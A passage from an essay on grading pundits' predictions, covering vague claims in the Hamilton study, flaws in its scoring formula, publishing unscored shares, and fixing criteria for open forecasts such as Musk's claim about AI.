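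A more serious objection is that strict rules protect people who speak vaguely, because a claim that nobody can grade can't become a miss. This happened in the Hamilton study, where the columnist Maureen Dowd got the second-best score, with nine of 11 predictions correct, even though she had expected Hillary Clinton to win the Democratic nomination in 2008. The students noted that she tended to write things they couldn't measure, such as "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary". They also replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, and this removed the vaguest pundits from the study.

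Their score had a related flaw. Each correct prediction counted as 1, each wrong one as −1 and each hedge as 0, and the score was the average multiplied by ten. Someone whose definite predictions are right 40% of the time would score −2 by making only definite predictions and 0 by always hedging.

Scorers should keep vague pundits in the record and publish the share of their claims that nobody could score. Suppose two pundits each made 30 predictions. Ten of the first pundit's were clear enough to score, and eight of those came true. The second had 27 that could be scored, and 18 came true. Their hit rates are 80% and 67%. But the first pundit's rate on all 30 could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, depending on what the 20 vague predictions meant, while the second's must be between 60% and 70%. Publishing the unscored share lets readers see that the 80% means very little. This doesn't penalize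 vagueness. A pundit who only says that things "could" happen gets no score, but he can't claim a good one.

Graders can't forget what happened, so the protocol gives them less to decide. By the time they see a claim, other people have fixed its meaning and deadline, and its difficulty comes from old odds where those exist. For Marcus's claim, graders only have to decide what AI could do in December 2025, and knowing the outcome helps them do that. The weak point is the criteria writers, because almost anyone who understands AI well enough to write criteria for claims about 2025 also knows how those claims turned out.

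One proposed check is to give half of the writers the opposite claim, for example that AI would *not* be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. If both halves write fair criteria, they should draw the line between true and false in about the same place. If each half makes its own claim easier or harder to satisfy, the gap between the two lines would measure that bias.

A better solution is to write criteria for old claims while they are still open, as Tetlock did when he published his panels' readings in 2015. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably exceed all humans within five years. As of October 2026, two and a half years remain, so people can decide what he meant, ask him whether their reading is correct, and record the current odds before anyone knows the answer.
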